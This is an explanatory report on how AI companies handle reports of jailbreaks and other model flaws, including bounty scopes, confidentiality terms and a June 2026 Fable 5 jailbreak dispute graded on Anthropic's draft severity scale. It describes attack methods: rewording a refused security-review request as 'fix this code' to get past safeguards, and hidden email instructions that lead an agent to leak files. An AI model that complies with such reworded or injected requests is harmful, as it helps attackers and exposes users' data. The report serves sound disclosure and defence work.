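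Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that researchers measure how often a bad output appears. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version of the model and whether the person reporting the flaw used it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name.

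Staff also check whether the flaw is within the programme's scope. A jailbreak report is especially likely to fail this check, because many programmes accept only software flaws. The company may tell the researcher to write to a general safety address instead, possibly with no reward or promise of a reply.

If the flaw is in scope, the company grades its severity, which affects how soon it acts and how much it pays. The company then needs to fix the flaw. If engineers block one jailbreak prompt, many rewordings of it may still work, so the engineers may have to retrain a classifier or the model itself.

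Google and Anthropic pay only the first person to report a flaw. They therefore have to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, which Brown and Jaycox say is hard with jailbreaks. If someone else had reported a similar trick with different wording a week earlier, the researcher in the example might get nothing. This can happen with software flaws too. In May 2026, Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands, and it warned that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. One general fix is better than dozens of small ones, but people who find a new bypass in the meantime may not be paid.

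The last step is publication, if the programme's terms allow it.

### What 264 AI companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. The companies ranged from model developers to makers of data science software and came from product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner. For each company, the researchers looked for a reporting channel on bug bounty platforms, through web searches and in the standard file that many websites use to list a security contact. They collected 168 policies and extracted everything in them about AI.

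Researchers found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules but didn't pay for them, and the other 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks. Model developers did much better than the rest. Nearly half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

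Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. Model extraction, one of the types in the table, means stealing a model's parameters or copying its abilities.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
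| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage covers only the companies that mention that type of flaw. The 27% for jailbreaks is three companies out of 11, and one more accepting them would raise it to 36%. The three that explicitly accept jailbreaks are about 1% of all 264 companies, though others may accept them without saying so.

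The ranking makes sense if companies mostly pay for flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable effect on security, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned problems reproducing such flaws, and two said they could not be patched.

Whether a flaw is in scope may therefore depend on how the researcher describes it. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files, a company that has never mentioned prompt injection might still accept a report about the leaked files. The pathogen jailbreak is harder to present this way, because nobody has broken into anything and the likely victims are not the company's customers.

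Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 "proactive" for clarifying how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and publish guidance on them. Another 29 mostly just list the AI products or flaws they cover. The remaining eight send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing, as OpenAI did at the time.

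The largest group is the 115 "silent" companies, which have reporting channels but no AI rules. A silent company may still accept reports of AI flaws. The coding company Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Another 49 silent companies use bounty platforms whose forms let people choose an AI category.

The third profile, "restrictive", has 103 companies, but only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of them may be young firms that have not yet set one up. The "proactive" label is also slightly misleading, because it reflects how clearly a company explains its rules more than how much it accepts. Google is in that group even though it excludes jailbreaks.

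The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies up to the end of 2024, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only about 5% of companies accept reports about such content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and to inputs designed to make a model fail, which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

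This is good evidence that bug bounties do not cover many of the AI failures that reach the news. It is weaker evidence that companies have the wrong priorities, because the database depends heavily on press reports. Journalists can easily find a chatbot's false statement, while a company may fix a theft quietly or never notice it. False statements also rarely have a single fix that a company could pay for. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track such problems separately instead of including them in bug bounties.

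Their data end in August 2025, before several of the programmes now open to people who find jailbreaks.

### The largest developers' programmes

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers problems that can cause harm without being security flaws in the usual sense. These include prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. An outsider who reports a way to evade bans could help OpenAI enforce them against attackers. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear, separate fix.

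OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private campaigns. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required one prompt to get answers to all five of the company's biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed received the full reward.

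Anthropic has a similar private bounty, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the rules. It also has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it announced after it restored access to Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the open programme's terms.

| | OpenAI biology bounty | Anthropic biology bounty | Anthropic cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to set biology questions | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
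| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Confidentiality agreement | Yes | Yes, even for fixed jailbreaks | No |
| Publication | Restricted by the agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say both companies' private bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies mention only biology on their own pages. Someone who found a jailbreak for chemical weapons would therefore probably not qualify for either bounty.

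Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and Anthropic accepts other jailbreaks by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside these bounties have nowhere safe to report such jailbreaks is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. The researcher in the example could use the form without first signing a confidentiality agreement. But the form solves only part of the problem, because Anthropic does not promise on that page to reply, pay or agree to publication.

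Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. Brown and Jaycox explained in 2024 that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge, and that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model. They acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm, and said Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study them. In its first year, the programme received over 140 reports about generative AI products, and about one in six led to a fix or other mitigation. This was similar to the rate across Google's other bounties, though the scope for AI reports was fairly narrow.

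According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026 and relied on feedback tools inside its products. Of the tools they tried, one lets the user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but sends no acknowledgement. Another is for reporting illegal content, and Google states there that it does not guarantee any action. Neither lets the user explain how the jailbreak works, so Google could block the reported answer and still leave the method working for other questions.

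Meta and xAI offer even less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers' bounties for universal jailbreaks. It found that xAI had none and that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, such as attacks that extract training data. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has since offered a bounty for security flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it directs reports of problems with the model to a safety email address. They say Meta still excludes jailbreaks.

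### Secrecy, safe harbour and grading

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several very harmful answers, including partly blacked-out instructions for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

This is one case, told by the person who sent the report. xAI might have acted on the report without replying, but Barton-Cooper would have had no way of knowing that, or when it was safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars have warned that this fear can stop developers from documenting risks. But nothing in the xAI case shows that fear of lawsuits was the reason for the silence, and an overworked or neglected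 inbox would explain it just as well.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the private bounties' confidentiality agreements most strongly. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers traditionally kept quiet for only a few months and could still tell other affected companies privately. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

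These terms are a serious problem when a jailbreak affects several companies. If the researcher in the example joined Anthropic's bounty and reported the pathogen jailbreak there, it is unclear whether they could warn the second company. By contrast, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for software flaws, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to every affected company, and promises never to restrict such reports. Its published terms for the biology bounty contain no exception for such reports.

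The companies have good reason to want some secrecy. Attackers can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes it, and in biology the model's answers may also be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies.

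This seems a reasonable compromise, because the danger of early publication justifies a delay much better than permanent silence. Someone might adapt an old jailbreak or use it on another company's model, but withholding the full prompt makes that harder, and the other company can protect itself only if it knows about the jailbreak.

Anthropic has accepted similar terms for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it did so because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over the model's cyber abilities. The timing fits, but Anthropic may also consider biological jailbreaks more dangerous to discuss. A software company can often patch a flaw that attackers are using much faster than anyone could protect people against a new pathogen.

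Terms that allow publication can still give the company a lot of control. Anthropic's public bounty for software flaws requires researchers to wait for the company's written confirmation before they disclose a flaw, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. Google pays only if researchers give it reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw. Brown and Jaycox sum up Google's position as "we buy bugs, not silence", but Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

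Researchers also worry about losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that leading companies' terms of service banned much independent safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith within its rules. Some companies supported the idea, but several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

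Promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith have become fairly common in disclosure policies that cover AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. But their wording may not protect jailbreak researchers. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its disclosure policy in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so, and the promise does not mention account bans. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who look for jailbreaks at all.

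The problem is practical as well as legal, because a person searching for a jailbreak can look just like an attacker to a company's monitors. People accepted into Anthropic's biology bounty get free access to a version of the model set aside for testing. They must also register with an address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, which should make it easier for Anthropic to recognise them. An outsider using the public form has to find the jailbreak first, probably from an ordinary account.

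The companies also grade the reports themselves. Anthropic pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate, and sets the amount at its sole discretion using an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

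The two propose that companies publish their grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. For biology, a very detailed rubric could show attackers which information matters most, so an appeal to a trusted expert may be more practical than full publication. An appeal would also take company time and money, and would probably help only if the expert could see the harmful answers. Anthropic and its partners have published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which is a step towards common grading.

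The companies' other main argument is that they can't fix jailbreaks one at a time. OpenAI used to exclude model safety problems from its bounty because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted by Piao and colleagues). Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims can be true, because reports are useful to a defence that can learn from examples even when no single report leads to a complete fix. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is therefore a better reason for not promising a deadline for fixes than for refusing reports.

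The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute warned in September 2025 that sorting and managing flaw reports could be a significant burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised companies to deal with weaknesses they already know about before inviting the public to look for more.

None of these programmes' public rules or announcements includes figures on how long the company takes to fix a jailbreak. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but acknowledgement is only the first step towards a fix. Google's figure of one in six is the share of reports that led to action, not how long that action took. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mentioned AI made some commitment about response times, but these commitments don't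 show how long responses actually take. Without dates for the report and the fix, outsiders can't tell whether a private bounty gets a dangerous jailbreak fixed in two days or six months.

### When a flaw affects several companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so the researcher in the example may not have found every affected company. The researcher usually has to tell the others too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling out the forms for a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more.

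The companies could share flaws privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This could be the fastest route, because the recipients know how to test a jailbreak and already have people working on safeguards, but it does not help developers outside the group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement, since outsiders cannot currently tell whether members exchange jailbreaks every week or hardly ever.

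FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is meant to let a researcher write one report and send it to many organisations. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, bounty platforms and security bodies. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not take the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

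For other flaws, the researcher fills in six required fields and can add more, up to about 30. FLARE-AI suggests which developers, security organisations and databases should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them. It then produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. By default it does not keep a copy, so there is no central store of unfixed jailbreaks for attackers to steal. But the more recipients a report has, the more places it could leak from.

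People who find a flaw can report it to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the process. The report enters VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Staff there and at a specialised AI incident team review it, look for other products with the same weakness and, if they think it worthwhile, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a warning and give the flaw a CVE number, which security teams worldwide use to identify it.

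This would help the researcher most if the jailbreak also affected products they had never tested, such as a medical chatbot built on one of the two models. CERT/CC could contact the companies that make those products, although it can't force anyone to fix a flaw. CVE numbers suit software better than jailbreaks because a company can say which version of a program contains a flaw. A jailbreak may stop working when the company updates a classifier and start working again after another update, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

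Documented use of FLARE-AI has so far been mainly testing. Security researchers used early versions to write reports about real flaws they had already found, and the developers revised the form based on their comments. At its release, Zhu and colleagues described FLARE-AI as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They have not published figures on how many reports arrived or led to a fix, and Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

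The UK proposals are at an earlier stage. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute offered advice on designing disclosure programmes for "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks and similar methods. They did not set up a shared channel. They recommended a clear scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They left open how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several models, and how public the programmes should be.

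A US executive order of 2 June 2026 orders the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* describes it as a voluntary effort, led by the Treasury Department with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They are to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those they find, and decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists the same tasks and notes that most of the order's measures were due within 30 to 60 days.

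None of those tasks involves jailbreaks. The clearinghouse could handle a flaw that an AI model finds in a bank's software, but a trick that makes the model answer questions about pathogens appears to be outside its remit. Carnegie Mellon describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as positioned to become part of this reporting chain, which is more a hope for the future than an account of how they have been used. The government could extend the clearinghouse to jailbreaks, but it would need people who can test AI safeguards and a way to send a working jailbreak to every affected developer without attackers getting it.

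## Grading and fixing a reported jailbreak: the Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's two newest models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. The company and the US government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and had no common scale for grading it, though Anthropic has since drafted one.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It made Fable 5 available to everyone but offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

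That week, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also resells its models. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, though the date is not public. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that other companies' models were also a concern.

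At least five companies besides Amazon called senior government officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that several companies had jailbroken the model. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the other callers may only have been passing on their worries.

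The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both versions may be partly true, because Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and officials could easily have taken that as a refusal.

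Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

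US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including the Americans the order allowed to keep using the models.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

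Coordinated disclosure normally gives a company weeks or months to fix a flaw before it becomes public. In this case, the government learned of the jailbreak within two days of the release and demanded action within 90 minutes. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in that time, so Anthropic could meet the demand only by withdrawing the models.

### How serious the finding was

Neither Amazon nor the government has published the evidence. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic gave her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion.

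In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code." They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

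A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris nevertheless considers the request ordinary defensive work and denies that it bypassed the safeguards. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is evidence of how much defenders value such models, but it is weak evidence about the finding, because Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the paper.

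Officials took the finding much more seriously. They said the jailbreak gave access to dangerous parts of the Mythos model, and one told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because none had reached that level. Anthropic replied that the technique had produced nothing special.

To support this, Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

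This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what the technique could do with harder material. The flaws were either already public, in which case a model might have learned about them in training, or planted by the researchers. If Fable 5 had been asked to fix a program with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, and had repaired it, the same three words would have given an attacker something new. Anthropic could test this by giving Fable 5 the request with code whose flaws Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, but it has published no such result.

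The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic's position. The company's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its account of 30 June added the exploit. The exploit may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since people often check a repair by trying the attack again. But under the policy Anthropic published in July, Fable 5's classifiers should block exploit development, so the safeguards seem to have failed in that one case, even if the result was of little use to an attacker.

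### What the fix achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong.

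The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more, which makes the 99% figure hard to judge. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could block the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The extra refusals partly support that prediction, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much worse the model became for defenders.

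Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit in Anthropic's test. So for the examples in Amazon's report, an attacker may still get much the same help from Opus 4.8 after the fix, unless that model's safeguards prevent it. The fix makes a bigger difference for flaws that only Fable 5 could have found.

The 99% is a share of attempts that use one known technique, so it can't show how the model would handle others. In an invented example, attackers send 10,000 harmful requests, of which 200 use the reported technique and 9,800 use other methods. The old safeguards stop none of the 200 and 95% of the rest:

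share blocked before the fix = (0 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 93.1%

The new classifier stops 198 of the 200 and makes no difference to the others:

share blocked after the fix = (198 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 95.1%

The company can truthfully say it blocks 99% of attempts with the reported technique, even though its protection has improved by only two percentage points. Attackers who notice that the technique no longer works will stop using it, and their success will depend entirely on the other methods. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* similarly notes that the classifier targets the reported prompt while the model can still find the vulnerabilities.

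Tests with other techniques are more informative about Fable 5's general resistance than the 99% figure. CNAS notes that, according to the model's launch documents, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent sessions within days. Anthropic evidently did not consider this jailbreak universal, because it said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one. FAR.AI did not find one either when it tested Fable 5 in July, after the model returned.

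### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
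|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert has to pick the few good answers from many bad ones |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it secret |

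Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak might take great skill in prompting but give the attacker only what a beginner's hacking guide contains. Graders judge ease of weaponization as if the attacker already knows the technique, because discoverability covers how hard the technique is to learn.

They then add up the scores:

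initial score = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

The total determines the level. If capability gain is zero, however, grading stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in ordinary tutorials gets CJS-0.

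Anthropic wants each level to be several times as serious as the one below, which partly justifies adding the scores. If each extra point on any axis meant about three times the danger, two extra points would mean about nine times, so adding points would amount to multiplying the dangers. But Anthropic does not claim that the points are this precise.

Adding the scores can still produce odd rankings. Suppose the other three axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A well-known trick that makes a model slightly more useful than a free scanning tool might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the others, for a total of 13. A secret technique that lets experts find flaws that no other tool can might score 4 for capability gain and 1, 1 and 0 on the others, for a total of only 6, though many defenders would worry about it more.

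Anthropic partly deals with this by letting graders use judgment to raise the final level but never to lower it. They may raise it if the jailbreak has produced a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings. Graders could therefore raise the level of the secret technique but not lower that of the well-known trick.

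### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of other programs use. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's grade depends on when someone finds the jailbreak.

In Anthropic's example, no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have scored high on capability gain. With invented scores of 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease and 2 for discoverability, the total would be 10. Graders could also have raised the level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software.

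If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in the same way today, capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw. Grading stops there, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the other six points don't count.

Grading a jailbreak against other available tools makes sense for deciding what to fix this week. But the grade is out of date as soon as another widely available model catches up, so it should include a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Without these, a company could not tell whether an old CJS-3 was still urgent. Outsiders seeing a new CJS-0 also could not tell whether the company's safeguards were strong or other models' safeguards were weak.

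A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. Suppose companies release five models over two years, each slightly better at hacking than the last, and someone jailbreaks every one. Each jailbreak gets a low score because it adds little compared with the previous model, even though the fifth would be very serious compared with the tools available two years earlier. And if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model get lower scores, although attackers overall have become more dangerous. Graders could avoid this by also scoring each jailbreak against a baseline set once a year.

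Grades can also rise. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but gets the maximum score once it is public. If a company waits to act because the score is low, the score may rise suddenly and leave it little time to respond.

### Who grades, and who settles disputes

Anthropic's draft does not assign the grading to an independent body or provide a way to appeal. For now, Anthropic itself reviews the cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that people submit, and it proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds. So the company would grade its own safeguards, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objections to that would still apply.

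The rule against lowering a grade gives little protection here, because a company that wanted a low grade could choose low scores on the axes. Capability gain is the axis where this could lower the grade most, because scoring it 0 instead of 1 ends the grading and keeps all the other points from counting.

Two graders who disagreed only about capability gain could grade the Amazon finding very differently. Anthropic's tests suggest a capability gain of 0, which would make it CJS-0. An official who thought the technique might also work on harder flaws could give it 1. "Fix this code" is so simple that it would probably get the full 4 points for discoverability. It also needs little skill in prompting, though the manual steps would reduce its score for ease. With 1 for capability gain and 2 each for breadth and ease, the total would be 9.

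Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave companies a shared way to describe how severe a flaw is, but many used its scores alone to decide what to repair first, without asking whether attackers were exploiting the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and adopted a decision process that takes exploitation into account.

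Resilient Cyber wants jailbreak grades to reflect what the model has access to, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's live systems. This is a good objection for businesses that build products on a model, but it applies less to an attacker who opens an Anthropic account and connects the model to their own tools, because the attacker decides what the model can access.

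A more serious gap is that none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak. Yet Anthropic says it would begin temporary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to cause devastating damage to banks or power grids. For models with 30-day retention, Anthropic could search its logs for the reported technique and include the result in the grade.

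Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent organisation to own the scale. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit that maintains widely used lists of software risks and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The founding members of that project include the article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so companies would still have some influence over the scale, but no single developer would control it. Other scales already exist, such as *Jailbreak Evaluation* from 0DIN, an organisation that pays bounties for jailbreaks. It gives a score from 0 to 10 that partly reflects how many models and companies a technique affects. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure this, although a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to be fixed separately by each company.

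### A standing process for jailbreak incidents

CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and grade it. They would also tell other parts of the government about the finding and decide when it was safe to make public. Every month they would meet AI companies to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

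Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's, but not completely.

| What the graders ask | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it help attackers? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
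| Does it work in long agent sessions? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth would be a useful addition, since an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can carry out much more of an attack than a chatbot that gives one bad answer. CNAS would also match the response to the grade, starting with a patch, then making broader changes to the safeguards, then restricting access to people who have proved their identity, and finally shutting the model down. If a jailbreak had already spread, the government could help likely targets strengthen their defences.

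A government grader would have less reason than the developer to play down a finding. But it might have other interests, especially if the government was in a dispute with the company, as it was with Anthropic. The NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so its goals may not always match those of defenders. Publishing each grade and the reasons for it, without dangerous details, would help outside experts notice unfair grades from either the government or the developer.

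Anthropic has accepted part of this approach. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials about significant jailbreaks, and let them test the fixes. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Whether a grade would have changed the June decision

A CJS-0 grade from Anthropic would have repeated an argument the company had already made to officials before Lutnick's letter arrived. Amodei and others had told them that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report that officials were unmoved because they felt they had "proof".

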